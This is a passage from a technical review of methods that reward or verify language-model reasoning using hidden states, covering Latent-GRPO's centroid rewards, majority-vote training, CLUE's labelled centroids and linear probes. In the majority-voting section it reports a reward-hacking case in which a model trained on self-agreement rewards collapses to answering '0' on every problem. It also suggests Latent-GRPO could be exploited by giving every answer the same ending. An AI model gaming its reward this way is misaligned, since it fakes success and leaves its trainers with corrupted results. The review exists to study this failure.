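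Across all groups, they report that the rollout closest to the centroid was also the external scorer's top choice about 85% of the time. How far this is from chance depends on how many rollouts tied for the top score. A random pick would match 12.5% of the time if only one of the eight rollouts in each group had the top score, but 87.5% of the time if seven shared it and any of them counted as a match.

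Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Makes Might*, looked at many more questions and got a less encouraging result. They sampled ten rollouts from Qwen3-4B for each of 1,000 mathematics problems and compared the last layer's states in pairs, at three positions:

- Just before the command that puts the final answer in a box, pairs of correct rollouts were clearly more similar than pairs with at least one wrong rollout.
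- At the start of the answer itself, nearly all pairs had a cosine close to 1.
- At the last token, which is where Latent-GRPO takes its states, the distributions for correct and wrong pairs overlapped. Wang and colleagues attribute the similarity there to formatting.

This could still be consistent with the GSM8K plot, whose distributions pool 1,000 questions. If the typical similarity varies a lot between questions, pooling can hide a separation that exists within each one. But a handful of single-question plots is weak evidence that the last token separates correct from incorrect rollouts in general.

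According to Wang and colleagues, correct rollouts converge before the boxed answer because they are about to write the same answer. They didn't report results separately for wrong rollouts that share an answer, which would have tested this explanation directly.

They also trained Qwen3-4B with a checker's rewards plus a small extra term that pulls hidden states together. The checker's rewards alone gave an average of 41.74% on four competition benchmarks. Pulling the correct rollouts together just before the box raised this to 49.68%. Pulling *all* rollouts together at that position, whether correct or not, gave 42.61%, and pulling the correct ones together at the last token gave 40.99%. In these runs, then, making rollouts more alike helped substantially only when a checker had first picked out the correct ones, and only at the right token. (Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of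 a run, which adds some noise.)

### Five wrong answers against three right ones

To see what IRCE does when the majority is wrong, suppose that five of eight rollouts share a wrong answer and their states all point in the same direction, at 0°. The other three are correct, and their states point in a direction 60° away.

The plain average lies at 21.8°, closer to the wrong rollouts because there are more of them. The distances are 0.38 for the wrong rollouts and 0.65 for the correct ones, with a standard deviation of 0.13. In step 4, each wrong rollout therefore gets about 2,900 times the weight of a correct one, and the centroid jumps to 0.01°. The distances are now further apart, so $\sigma$ is larger and the weighting is gentler. The centroid moves back to 3.4°, then to 2.6°, 2.8° and 2.7°. (With the other common formula for the standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight,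 it settles at about 3.5°.)

The five wrong rollouts end up at a distance of about 0.05 and the three correct ones at about 0.96. After rescaling, the wrong rollouts get a reward of 1 and the correct ones get 0. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of +0.77 and −1.29, so training makes the wrong answer more likely and the correct one less likely.

The number of repetitions doesn't matter here, because repeating the update moves the centroid towards whichever cluster was closer to the average at the start, and that was the wrong one. Any angle that keeps the two clusters apart gives the same rewards as 60°.

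IRCE can find a correct minority if the wrong rollouts differ from each other. Suppose the three correct rollouts share one direction, and the five wrong ones are at right angles to them and to each other. Each correct rollout then has a total similarity of 3 to the group, counting itself, and each wrong one has a total of 1. The centroid settles on the correct rollouts, which get the reward of 1. If the wrong rollouts instead have a cosine of $c$ with each other, their total is $1 + 4c$, and the starting centroid lies closer to them once $c$ exceeds 0.5.

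So the method works if errors are sufficiently diverse. Whether incorrect rollouts scatter depends on the questions and the model, and sometimes they don't. On one AIME problem that Wang and colleagues describe, 11 of 32 rollouts from a trained model were correct, while 8 gave the same wrong answer, 291. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026), the most common answer from Qwen3-4B-Base was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. These counts are for answers, and two rollouts with the same answer needn't have similar hidden states. But if they don't, it is harder to explain why correct rollouts cluster.

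### The comparison with majority voting

*TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, rewards agreement directly by giving 1 to every rollout with the group's most common final answer and 0 to the rest. In the example with five wrong and three correct rollouts, its rewards are the same as IRCE's.

In general, IRCE is closely related to voting on final answers. If rollouts with the same answer had a cosine of 1 and rollouts with different answers had a cosine of 0, each rollout's total similarity to the group would equal the number of votes for its answer, and the starting centroid would lie closest to the winning answer. Real cosines lie in between, so IRCE is more like a soft vote. Its practical advantages over an ordinary vote are that it needs no program to extract and compare final answers and can rank rollouts that share an answer. A disadvantage is that the way an answer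 ends, including its layout, can affect the vote.

Zhang and colleagues compared Latent-GRPO with a rule-based checker and a GPT-4o judge, but not with majority voting. Because majority voting uses only the answers, comparing against it would show whether the hidden states add any information.

Voting has been popular enough for researchers to document its failures well. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what it converges to. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. If one update went all the way to its optimum, the new probability would be

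$$p' = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + (1 - p)}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, a wrong answer that starts at a probability of 62.5% (five out of eight) rises to 82%, 92% and 97% over three updates. Real training steps raise the probability by less, but He and colleagues prove that the probability of the initial majority answer, right or wrong, still approaches 1 as long as it remains the majority answer and becomes more likely at each step.

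*Co-RL* (2026) reaches a similar result for GRPO. If $p$ is now the probability of a correct rollout and the group has $K$ rollouts (an odd number, to avoid ties), then $p$ changes at the rate

$$\dot p = \eta\, p(1-p)\, G_K(p), \qquad G_K(p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{sign}\left(C - \tfrac{K}{2}\right) \frac{\sqrt{C(K-C)}}{K}\right],$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $C$ is the number of correct rollouts. For $K = 3$, $G_K$ simplifies to $\sqrt{2}\,p(1-p)(2p-1)$, which is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below. For any odd $K$, a model that is right more than half the time on a question gets better at it, and one that is right less than half the time gets worse. (This treats all wrong rollouts as one bloc. If errors disagree, a correct answer can win with fewer votes.)

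The same equation would hold for IRCE if each answer's hidden states formed a tight cluster, because the rewards would be the same.

When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority-vote rewards, the model initially matched or beat one trained with true labels on three competition benchmarks. Later, its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Accuracy also rose and then fell with four other rewards based on the model's own confidence, and even the most stable settings they found collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports that training with majority-vote rewards made Qwen2.5-7B more consistent on AIME 2024 much faster than training with true labels did, without a matching gain in accuracy.

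*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme case. After 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B answered "0" to unrelated problems. In one rollout its reasoning reached the correct 68.4 grams of sucrose, and in another the correct formula for a wheel's maximum speed, but it gave 0 as the final answer both times. All the rollouts gave the same answer, so they all received the full reward.

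A model might be able to do the same with Latent-GRPO, since it gets a higher reward for ending in a more typical state and could do so by giving every answer the same ending. IRCE computes new centroids as the model changes, which Zhang and colleagues consider a strength because the reward stays matched to the model's current hidden states. But this also means that no fixed target would correct the model if all its rollouts drifted together. Their experiments lasted two passes through the data, which may be too short for such a collapse to appear, and included a penalty for moving away from the original model.

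More rollouts per group would help with only part of the problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split the error of a vote into two parts. The first is sampling error, which shrinks as groups get larger. If a model picks the right one of two answers 60% of the time, the wrong answer wins a vote among eight rollouts 17% of the time and ties 23% of the time. The second is the bias that arises when the model's most probable answer is wrong, and larger groups only make that wrong result more certain. They note that this bias generally can't be identified without outside supervision, and the same is true of the bias in a centroid computed without labels.

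### Why a wrong vote can still improve the model

Voting often raises a model's accuracy on new questions, which is puzzling if it can only reinforce what the model already prefers. Wilson and colleagues argue that the earlier analyses look at one question at a time, while training updates the same parameters for all questions. In their measurements, when a batch contains 64 or more questions, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question comes from that question, and the rest comes from others in the batch.

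The effect of wrong votes therefore depends on whether their errors point the same way. For five models, Wilson and colleagues used the same rollouts to compute the updates that majority voting and true labels would produce. The votes' errors were about as unrelated across questions as random rewards, so they mostly cancelled, while the correct signal added up. Once corrected for sampling noise, the two updates pointed in the same direction to within measurement error. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, yet the whole update was estimated to make correct answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

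They then flipped some of the true labels. Flipping 20% at random did not change the direction of the expected update. Flipping 20% by a shared rule, which penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, reduced the expected update's cosine with the true update to 0.29. With 31% flipped by this rule, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly the wrong way.

A reward can improve a model without being right about most of the difficult questions, so Latent-GRPO's gains in accuracy are weak evidence that correct rollouts cluster. A sharper test would check whether IRCE's mistakes cancel or add up. They should largely cancel if they are specific to each question, and add up if IRCE tends to give higher rewards to the same kind of rollout everywhere, such as one with a standard length or layout. The published results on Latent-GRPO don't show which is the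 case.

The cancellation has limits. In the longer comparison by Wilson and colleagues, the accuracy of the majority answer on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with true labels. Wilson and colleagues also used 256 questions per update, whereas Zhang and colleagues used one, so Latent-GRPO's errors would have to cancel over many successive updates. Most of Latent-GRPO's experiments are on Qwen models. Wilson and colleagues point out that these models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so a control with random rewards would have been useful.

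### Training results

Zhang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on each of three datasets. One of them, Open-Platypus, mixes problems in science, logic, mathematics and programming. It has no rule-based comparison because many of its questions have no answer that a simple program could check.

| Dataset | Reward | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-4o judge | 53.52% | 64.20% | 72.12% |
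| | Rule-based | 58.41% | 71.55% | 79.87% |
| | Latent-GRPO | 61.25% | 73.88% | 82.34% |
| MATH | GPT-4o judge | 52.94% | 65.77% | 77.44% |
| | Rule-based | 55.63% | 42.14% | 62.63% |
| | Latent-GRPO | 58.47% | 78.51% | 77.53% |
| Open-Platypus | GPT-4o judge | 34.45% | 56.69% | 65.21% |
| | Latent-GRPO | 40.56% | 64.82% | 78.06% |

Latent-GRPO had the highest accuracy in every comparison, although it led the judge by only 0.09 points on MATH with the largest model. On Llama3.2-3B, which is from a different model family, it also beat the judge on all three datasets (for example, 78.62% against 71.34% on GSM8K).

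The rule-based results on MATH look wrong. Accuracy drops from 55.63% to 42.14% when the model grows from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, then rises to 62.63%. A larger model from the same family should do better with the same reward. The checker may have rejected many correct answers because of their format, or a run may have gone badly. Either way, we can't use Latent-GRPO's 36-point lead with the 1.7-billion-parameter model to measure how good hidden-state rewards are.

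GSM8K is the fairer comparison, and there Latent-GRPO beats the rule-based checker by 2.3 to 2.8 points, which is surprising because its reward has no access to the reference answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to a denser reward signal. This is possible, but they report only one accuracy for each setting and no spread between runs. The table also omits the models' accuracy before training, so readers can compare the rewards but can't tell how much training with any of them improved the models.

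A separate experiment includes untrained models. Zhang and colleagues trained on a mixture of datasets and tested on five benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500, MMLU (general knowledge) and BBH (varied reasoning tasks).

| Model | Average: untrained | Judge | Latent-GRPO | MATH-500: untrained | Judge | Latent-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 39.54 | 36.00 | 37.24 | 77.6 | 65.9 | 67.3 |
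| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.12 | 61.50 | 61.60 | 93.4 | 90.6 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.54 | 80.00 | 81.92 | 97.0 | 96.4 | 97.5 |

The paper concludes that Latent-GRPO "consistently maintains or surpasses" the untrained models, but the smallest model's average score fell by 2.3 points. Its MATH-500 score fell by 10.3 points, with smaller losses on MMLU and BBH, and it gained only on AIME 2025. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's average rose because of gains on MMLU and BBH, while its scores fell on all three mathematics benchmarks.

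Some of these changes may have nothing to do with training. The untrained scores on AIME and MATH-500 are identical to those in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) for "thinking" mode, in which the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so they probably come from that report's set-up. Changing the set-up can change scores a great deal. With thinking mode off, the 4-billion-parameter model in that report scores 84.8 on MATH-500 instead of 97.0, and 25.0 on AIME 2024 instead of 73.8. A different prompt or length limit could account for part of the smallest model's losses and part of the largest model's gains.

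The comparison with the judge avoids this difficulty if both trained models were tested under the same conditions. Latent-GRPO's average is higher by 1.24, 0.10 and 1.92 points. The differences are small, particularly as each AIME contest has only 30 problems. They support the claim that Latent-GRPO does about as well as a GPT-4o judge without the cost of calling it.

### A new centroid for every question

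Because IRCE discards its centroid after each question, even perfect results would leave the strong version of the separability assumption untested.

The plots from several datasets don't fill this gap. Zhang and colleagues take them as a sign that the structure is "universal rather than task- or model-specific", but the plots share only a shape, a dense core with scattered outliers. Each plot has its own centroid, and they don't show that the core for a science question is near the core for an algebra question, or that errors differ from correct answers along the same direction in both. If the last token's state mainly reflects the answer the model has just given, centroids for questions with different answers should lie in different places, and the distance from an earlier question's centroid would mostly measure how similar the two questions are.

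## Centroids computed from labelled past answers

CLUE, the method of Liang and colleagues, computes its centroids from past answers already labelled right or wrong, so it doesn't depend on the majority being right. But it does need the strong version of the separability assumption.

### From two hidden states to a verdict

CLUE works on models that write their reasoning between two markers, one that opens the thinking block and one that closes it. The procedure is short:

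1. For each past trace, compute the activation delta $\Delta$: the hidden states at the closing marker minus those at the opening marker, with one row for each of the $L$ layers. (With 28 layers and vectors of 1,536 numbers, it has 43,008 entries.)
2. Average the deltas of 10,000 correct mathematics traces to get the success centroid $V_+$, and those of 10,000 incorrect ones to get the failure centroid $V_-$.
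3. For a new trace, compute $\Delta$ and its average distance to each centroid over the layers:

$$d(\Delta, V) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert \Delta^{(\ell)} - V^{(\ell)} \rVert.$$

4. Call the trace correct if $d(\Delta, V_+) < d(\Delta, V_-)$.

There is no training, and the model itself stays frozen. CLUE needs reference answers or a checker only for the old questions.

Choosing among several answers to one question requires a continuous score, which can be computed from the distances. The margin $s = d(\Delta, V_-) - d(\Delta, V_+)$ is positive exactly when the decision rule's verdict is "correct". Ranking by $d(\Delta, V_+)$ alone is simpler but can give a different order, because a trace with an unusual delta may be far from both centroids and still be closer to the success one.

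The state at the opening marker comes before any of the reasoning, so it is the same for every rollout to a question. Subtracting it shifts all of that question's rollouts by the same vector, which leaves the distances between them unchanged but can change where they lie relative to another question's rollouts. With a linear score, $w \cdot \Delta = w \cdot h_{\text{end}} - w \cdot h_{\text{start}}$, and the last term acts as a separate threshold for each question. The subtraction therefore assumes that all questions share a direction but have different thresholds, and that the opening state supplies the threshold. This assumption is reasonable, but nothing guarantees that the subtraction removes the effect of difficulty.

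### A boundary that is almost flat

If CLUE squared its distances, it would be the ordinary nearest-centroid rule applied to one long vector, and so exactly linear. For a single layer, leaving out the squares makes no difference, because the smaller distance also has the smaller square. With several layers it does. Write $a_\ell$ for a trace's distance to the failure centroid at layer $\ell$ and $b_\ell$ for its distance to the success centroid. Since $a - b = (a^2 - b^2)/(a + b)$, the margin is

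$$s = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell} \frac{2\,(V_+^{(\ell)} - V_-^{(\ell)}) \cdot \left(\Delta^{(\ell)} - \tfrac{1}{2}(V_+^{(\ell)} + V_-^{(\ell)})\right)}{a_\ell + b_\ell}.$$

Each numerator is a linear score for one layer, but the sum isn't linear because the denominators vary from trace to trace. A layer counts for less when the trace lies far from both centroids in that layer.

In an example with three layers and one number per layer, the success centroid is 1 and the failure centroid is −1 at every layer, and a trace has the values 5, −0.9 and −0.9. Squared distances classify the trace as correct because the 5 outweighs the other two values. Unsquared distances classify it as incorrect because the layers contribute 2, −1.8 and −1.8 before averaging. Without squaring, no layer can contribute more than the distance between its two centroids, which is 2 here. The resulting boundary is flat where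 all three values lie between −1 and 1, and it bends where one of them leaves that range.

The bend is probably slight for real hidden states. In thousands of dimensions, most of a trace's distance from either centroid comes from variation unrelated to correctness. If that distance is about the same for all traces, the denominators barely change and the rule is close to linear. CLUE is then close to a test of linear separability, but it uses a direction fixed by the two means and doesn't correct for how the hidden states spread around them.

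### What goes into the two averages

Using 10,000 traces of each kind balances the totals, but it doesn't balance the questions. Suppose question $q$ supplies a share $\alpha_q$ of the correct traces, with mean delta $c_q$, and a share $\beta_q$ of the incorrect ones, with mean delta $e_q$. Then

$$V_+ - V_- = \sum_q \frac{\alpha_q + \beta_q}{2}\,(c_q - e_q) + \sum_q (\alpha_q - \beta_q)\,\frac{c_q + e_q}{2}.$$

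The first sum averages the differences between correct and incorrect traces for the same question. The second compares questions with mostly correct traces to questions with mostly incorrect ones, that is, easy questions to hard ones. It is guaranteed to be zero only if every question has the same proportion of correct traces. Otherwise, the direction from incorrect to correct traces is partly a direction from hard to easy questions.

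*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is an independent test of labelled centroids that controls for this by design. It used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. The researchers fed the answers to 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, took the hidden state at the last token, and tested on questions kept out of training. A rule with two centroids came within 0.02 AUROC of a trained linear probe. Rules that also modelled the shape of each class did no better, and splitting each class into two or three clusters lowered performance by 1.3 to 2.4 points.

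That is good support for summarising each class by a single mean. The main reservation is that the match with the probe holds inside a subspace of two to eight dimensions that Cho and colleagues chose using the labels. In the raw hidden states, which CLUE uses, the difference of means had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.91, and the subspace added 0.057 on average. The labels mattered much more than the subspace, since scores computed without them reached only 0.51 to 0.62. One-line answers about misconceptions are also much simpler than mathematical reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens.

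### Marking answers to two AIME contests

Liang and colleagues tested CLUE's verdicts on answers that Nemotron-1.5B and Polaris-4B, two models trained with reinforcement learning, gave to the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. For comparison, they had GPT-4o judge the same answers without seeing the reference solutions. In the table, "commoner class" is the accuracy of giving every trace the more frequent label, and all figures are percentages.

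| Model, contest | Accuracy: CLUE | Accuracy: commoner class | Correct traces recognised | Incorrect traces recognised | Balanced accuracy: CLUE | Balanced accuracy: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B, 2024 | 80.9 | 55.0 | 72.9 | 87.4 | 80.2 | 58.5 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, 2025 | 85.2 | 65.0 | 82.9 | 86.4 | 84.7 | 59.6 |
| Polaris-4B, 2024 | 81.1 | 79.2 | 89.5 | 51.3 | 70.4 | 73.7 |
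| Polaris-4B, 2025 | 77.7 | 75.4 | 80.7 | 70.1 | 75.4 | 59.8 |

CLUE beats the commoner class by 20 to 26 points for Nemotron-1.5B, but only by about 2 for Polaris-4B. (CLUE's rates for Polaris-4B fit together only if about 78% and 72% of the traces were correct, slightly fewer than the 79.2% and 75.4% that Liang and colleagues give elsewhere. Perhaps they left some traces out of this test. CLUE's lead would then be about 3 and 6 points.)

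CLUE's balanced accuracy is well above chance in all four cases and above GPT-4o's in three of them, but GPT-4o is a weak baseline. It dates from 2024 and isn't a reasoning model, and its balanced accuracy dropped to between 47% and 61% when it read the full reasoning as well as the answer. Liang and colleagues attribute its errors to optimism, a tendency to accept wrong answers. That explanation fits the results for Polaris-4B in 2025, where GPT-4o caught only 34.4% of the errors, but not those for Nemotron-1.5B, where it was about equally bad at recognising correct and incorrect answers.

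A more serious problem is that the table pools answers from different questions. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the AUROC of such a pooled test as

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1 - \lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which both traces answer the same question. With 30 questions and equally many rollouts for each, $\lambda$ can't exceed 1/30. At least 97% of the comparisons would then be between answers to different questions, which difficulty alone can decide.

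CLUE's table reports accuracies rather than AUROCs, but a rough calculation supports the same point. In 64 rollouts per question, Nemotron-1.5B never solved 7 of the 2024 problems and 11 of the 2025 problems, while Polaris-4B never solved 4 and 3, respectively. Suppose a rule labels every answer to these unsolved problems wrong and every other answer right. If the classification test used the same rollouts, the rule's balanced accuracy would be 71%, 78%, 82% and 70%, in the order of the table. The rule uses no information about individual traces, yet it comes within 10 points of CLUE in three cases and beats it in the fourth. It couldn't be used in practice because it requires the results in advance, but it shows how much of CLUE's performance could come from recognising hard questions.

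### Choosing among 64 answers

Reranking avoids this problem because it compares only answers to the same question. Liang and colleagues gave CLUE 64 rollouts per question and used its ranking in two ways. "Top@1" takes the best-ranked answer, and "top-maj@16" takes a majority vote among the best 16. The baselines are DeepConf, which relies on the model's confidence in its own tokens, and a vote among all 64 answers.

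The best-known result is for Nemotron-1.5B on AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 56.7% with the full vote to 70.0% with top-maj@16. The contest has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. It is easier to see what happened by counting problems:

| Model, contest | Random pick (expected) | Vote among 64 | DeepConf | CLUE top@1 | CLUE top-maj@16 | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
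| Nemotron-1.5B, 2024 | 13.5 | 17 | 17 | 20 | 21 | 23 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, 2025 | 10.5 | 11 | 9 | 12 | 13 | 19 |
| Polaris-4B, 2024 | 23.8 | 24 | 24 | 25 | 24 | 26 |
| Polaris-4B, 2025 | 22.6 | 24 | 22 | 23 | 25 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-8B, 2024 | 26.1 | 27 | 28 | 27 | 28 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-8B, 2025 | 22.7 | 25 | 26 | 25 | 26 | 28 |

The 13-point gain is four problems. If CLUE gained those four and lost none, the result is as likely by chance as four heads in a row, or one in 16. In the other five rows, top-maj@16 ties the full vote or beats it by one or two problems. This is mildly encouraging, but the rows aren't independent because the three models were tested on the same 60 problems.

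For the question of separability, a random pick is the more useful comparison, because a score that reflected only the difficulty of the question, and not the quality of individual answers, would do about as well as picking at random. On AIME 2024, CLUE's top choice for Nemotron-1.5B was right on 20 problems. A random pick would be right on 13.5 on average, with a standard deviation of at most 2.4, so the gap is unlikely to be luck. This is the best evidence in the paper that a direction learned from old questions can separate correct from incorrect answers *within* a new one.

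The gap is much smaller in the other five rows, totalling 6.3 problems. CLUE had its highest balanced accuracy, 84.7%, for Nemotron-1.5B on AIME 2025, but its top choice there was right on only 1.5 more problems than a random pick, when the largest possible gain was 8.5. This would be expected if much of the classification result came from telling hard questions from easy ones, though with 30 problems it could also be noise.

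Even a real separation within questions may reflect something other than the quality of the reasoning, such as the length of the trace. Wrong answers to a question may tend to follow longer traces, and the state at the closing marker may reflect how long the model has been writing. The comparison doesn't include a baseline that chooses the shortest trace, which would be an easy way to test this.

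### Does separation grow with depth?

Liang and colleagues also measured the distance between the two centroids, $\lVert V_+^{(\ell)} - V_-^{(\ell)} \rVert$, at each layer. They found that it rises with depth and usually peaks in the last layers, and they conclude that deeper layers carry stronger signals of correctness.

The distance between centroids depends on the scale of the vectors. Doubling every hidden state at one layer doubles the distance between the centroids there without changing how well the two groups are separated. In most current language models, hidden states get longer with depth. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, and *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that the vector's length (its norm) tends to grow whenever the additions point partly in the vector's existing direction. *LayerRoPE* (2026) calls this growth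 well known. For models with random initial weights, *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) proves that the expected squared norm after layer $\ell$ lies between $(1 + \ell/2)\,D$ and $(1 + 3\ell/2)\,D$, where $D$ is the number of entries in the vector.

The growth may carry no information about correctness. These models normalise each vector before the next layer uses it, so what that layer computes depends far more on the vector's direction than on its length, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out.

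Trained models can show an even steeper rise. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, report that the norm in Qwen3 models stays stable for most layers and then jumps in roughly the last quarter. This jump alone could produce a curve like CLUE's. They also find that norms differ with the task's subject and difficulty, so a method that compares raw distances may pick up difficulty through vector length.

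A fair comparison between layers needs a measure that stays the same when all the vectors grow together. One candidate is

$$D_\ell = \frac{\lVert V_+^{(\ell)} - V_-^{(\ell)} \rVert}{\sigma_\ell},$$

where $\sigma_\ell$ is the standard deviation within each class along the line that joins the centroids. If both classes are normally distributed along that line with the same spread, the AUROC is $\Phi(D_\ell/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the centroids are 2 apart at a middle layer, with a spread of 2, and 10 apart at the last layer, with a spread of 20. The distance has grown fivefold, but the AUROC has fallen from 0.76 to 0.64.

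An even simpler test would be to run the centroid rule on one layer at a time, with new questions, and report the AUROC among rollouts to the same question. Rescaling all deltas to unit length beforehand would show how much of the result depends on their length. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) describes a similar check for probes that recover the grammatical structure of sentences. Switching from raw to normalised states changed the probes' scores by 0.005 on average, and by more than 0.015 only at the deepest layers, where the norms grow sharply. This may not carry over to a distance between two means, which, unlike a trained probe, has no weights that can adjust to the scale of the input.

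Cho and colleagues compared layers by AUROC on new questions. In the eight models with a billion parameters or more, the best layer was between 46% and 75% of the way through the network. It was the last layer only in the three small GPT-2 models. These results are from TruthfulQA rather than AIME, so they don't refute Liang and colleagues, but they do show that the last layers don't always separate correct from incorrect answers best. This matters for CLUE because a layer's contribution to the margin grows in proportion to the scale of its vectors. The last layers therefore have the most influence on the verdict, even if earlier layers separate the answers better.

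Liang and colleagues also plot the deltas in two dimensions, where scale matters less. Correct and incorrect traces overlap in the shallow layers, start to separate in the middle layers and form compact clusters in the last ones. This is evidence that deeper layers separate the classes better, but each plot keeps only the two directions with the most variation. A shallow layer could separate the classes along a direction that varies less.

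### From a "separable signature" to "measurable differences"

The first version of the paper, from October 2025, claimed that hidden states encode correctness as a "geometrically separable signature". The version for the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), makes the weaker claim that correct and incorrect solutions show "measurable geometric differences". The main result is still the rise from 56.7% to 70.0%. The new abstract does not say which layers separate the solutions best, and it does not mention a normalised measure.

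The new wording, "measurable", is a much weaker claim than "separable". With 10,000 independent traces in each class, a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between the means would be easy to measure, at about 3.5 times its standard error, but it would be nearly useless for classification, with an AUROC of 0.51. CLUE's results on AIME are far better than that. If its scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the rates in the classification table would correspond to gaps of about 1.3 to 2 standard deviations between the means. Distributions that far apart still overlap considerably, so "separable" was too strong, though "measurable" may understate the result.

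Liang and colleagues also narrowed their claim from the 2025 abstract, which presented hidden states as a "unified foundation for verification". The 2026 abstract limits the claim to tasks with a reliable signal of success or failure, such as a checker or a reference answer, though its examples still include GPQA and a set of questions from many subjects. This limit follows from the method, because the quality of the centroids depends on the accuracy of the labels used to compute them.

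The gains in CLUE's abstract are for selecting and reranking finished answers, not for training a model with the score as its reward, despite the paper's new title. Training would change the model's hidden states with each update, while CLUE's centroids, unlike Latent-GRPO's, would stay fixed. They would gradually stop describing the model's correct and incorrect traces, and someone would have to generate and label new traces. Reranking avoids this problem because it doesn't update the model.

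## Classifiers trained to read answer correctness from hidden states

A centroid rule takes its direction from averages, which may not give the best one. A probe is a small classifier trained on a frozen model's hidden states. Training can find a better direction and reduce the influence of variation unrelated to correctness. Like CLUE, a probe needs labelled traces from other questions. It can also fit quirks of its training data much more easily than an average can, so only its results on held-out questions are meaningful.

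### Training a correctness probe

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, trained a typical linear probe on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters:

1. They had the model write one solution to each GSM8K question (7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing) and labelled each trace by its final answer. A trace that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning therefore counts as correct.
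2. The prompt made the model start each step with a marker and put a different marker before the final answer. They took the hidden state just before the answer marker, together with the change in the hidden state over the last step.
3. They reduced these vectors to 128 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variation.
4. They fitted logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, separately for each layer.
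5. They measured the AUROC on the test questions.

The third step guards against the meaningless perfect fits expected from Cover's count. A hyperplane can separate almost every labelling of 7,473 vectors in general position when each vector has 4,096 numbers, as this model's hidden states do, but almost none when each has only 128.

The probe's AUROC averaged 0.83 across layers and was highest at layer 29, at 0.87. The average is the safer figure because the best layer's score is partly luck. The probe uses more than length and confidence, since the same kind of classifier reached 0.65 with only the number of steps and 0.77 with features of the model's next-token predictions, such as their entropy. The probe still reached 0.85 after Sun and colleagues resampled the traces to balance their lengths.

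With one trace per question, however, every comparison is between answers to different questions, and the result can't support the weak version of the separability assumption. A probe for GRPO needs to rank rollouts to the *same* question, and one could train it for that directly. Take pairs in which $h_i$ comes from a correct rollout and $h_j$ from an incorrect one to the same question, and minimise

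$$\sum_{(i,j)} \log\left(1 + e^{-w \cdot (h_i - h_j)}\right).$$

The threshold $b$ cancels, and so does anything that shifts all of a question's rollouts by the same vector. Recognising easy questions therefore doesn't lower the probe's loss. However, questions with only correct or only incorrect rollouts contribute no pairs. The two trained reward models described below use the ordinary loss, which a probe can lower by recognising easy questions as well as good answers.

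### Linear and non-linear probes

A non-linear probe has its own layers between the hidden state and the score, so its boundary can curve. Comparing it with a linear probe on the same states and held-out questions gives some information about the geometry. If the two do equally well, a flat boundary is enough. If the non-linear probe does better, either the boundary is curved or the direction of correctness depends on something else in the state, as in the earlier example where correctness pointed up for one task and down for the other. If it does worse, it has probably overfitted.

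A large probe may also do part of the task itself. Suppose the hidden states contain the numbers 8 and 2 from a subtraction problem and the answer 5 that the model is about to give. A non-linear probe could learn to subtract, compare the result with 5 and report an error, even if the model computes nothing about whether its answer is right. A linear probe is much less able to do this. If the probe's output is used as a reward, it may not matter whether the probe or the model does the checking, but a probe that has learned subtraction will be no use for law questions.

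There is little direct evidence on how much non-linear classifiers outperform linear ones at reading correctness. The closest evidence comes from Cho and colleagues, whose rules for classifying one-line TruthfulQA answers did no better with curved boundaries than with two centroids. For reasoning, Du and colleagues trained a non-linear classifier but did not report a linear probe for comparison, so their results show how much information the states contain but not whether a hyperplane could extract it.

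### Latent Thinking Optimization

Du and colleagues test their method, Latent Thinking Optimization (LTO), mainly on Huginn-3.5B, a model that can reason without writing out its steps. The model starts from random noise, passes it through the same block of layers 32 times, and decodes an answer from the final state. The 32 successive states form a latent trajectory, and different starting noise can lead to a different answer.

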